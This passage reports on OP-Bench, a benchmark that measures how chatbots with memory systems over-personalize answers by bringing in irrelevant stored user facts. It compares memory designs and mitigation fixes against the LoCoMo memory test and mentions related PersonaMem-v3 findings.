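| Memory | Irrelevance, unrelated questions | Repetition | Overall |
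|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94 | 71.92 | 83.10 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.61 | 63.29 | 55.96 |
| MemU | 37.97 | 53.96 | 40.46 |

MemU, which summarizes memories, did worse than a system that simply looks up passages from past conversations. More elaborate systems generally scored lower, although they were often better at recalling information about the user.

The researchers identify two likely causes. The memory systems retrieved something even when nothing they had stored was relevant, and the language models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after an adjustment for length. (Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, but a high weight doesn't prove that a memory caused the error.)

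Hu and colleagues also tried five fixes that filter or condense the memories before the model answers. With GPT-4o-mini, some improved the over-personalization score by up to 20%, but these often lowered performance on LoCoMo, a separate test of how well a chatbot remembers its user, by up to 8.5%. Methods that kept LoCoMo results stable improved the over-personalization score by at most 6.7%. None came close to the score of the same model without memory.

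A chatbot with no memories is a demanding baseline because it can hardly overuse them. It gets a nearly perfect irrelevance score, just as an agent without a profile can avoid reciting one. Detecting underuse therefore requires the LoCoMo results alongside OP-Bench. Language models mostly wrote OP-Bench's questions. Each question requires only one answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure how annoying the errors become over a long conversation.

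Other evidence suggests that memory doesn't always worsen the overuse of personal facts. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built simulated digital lives for 200 users from more than a million anonymized social media interactions. They tested whether AI agents could use this history and recognize when to leave it out. They expected an "over-personalization tax", in which models that use personal information better also use it too often. In their experiments, though, adding a memory system made some models over-personalize more and others less.
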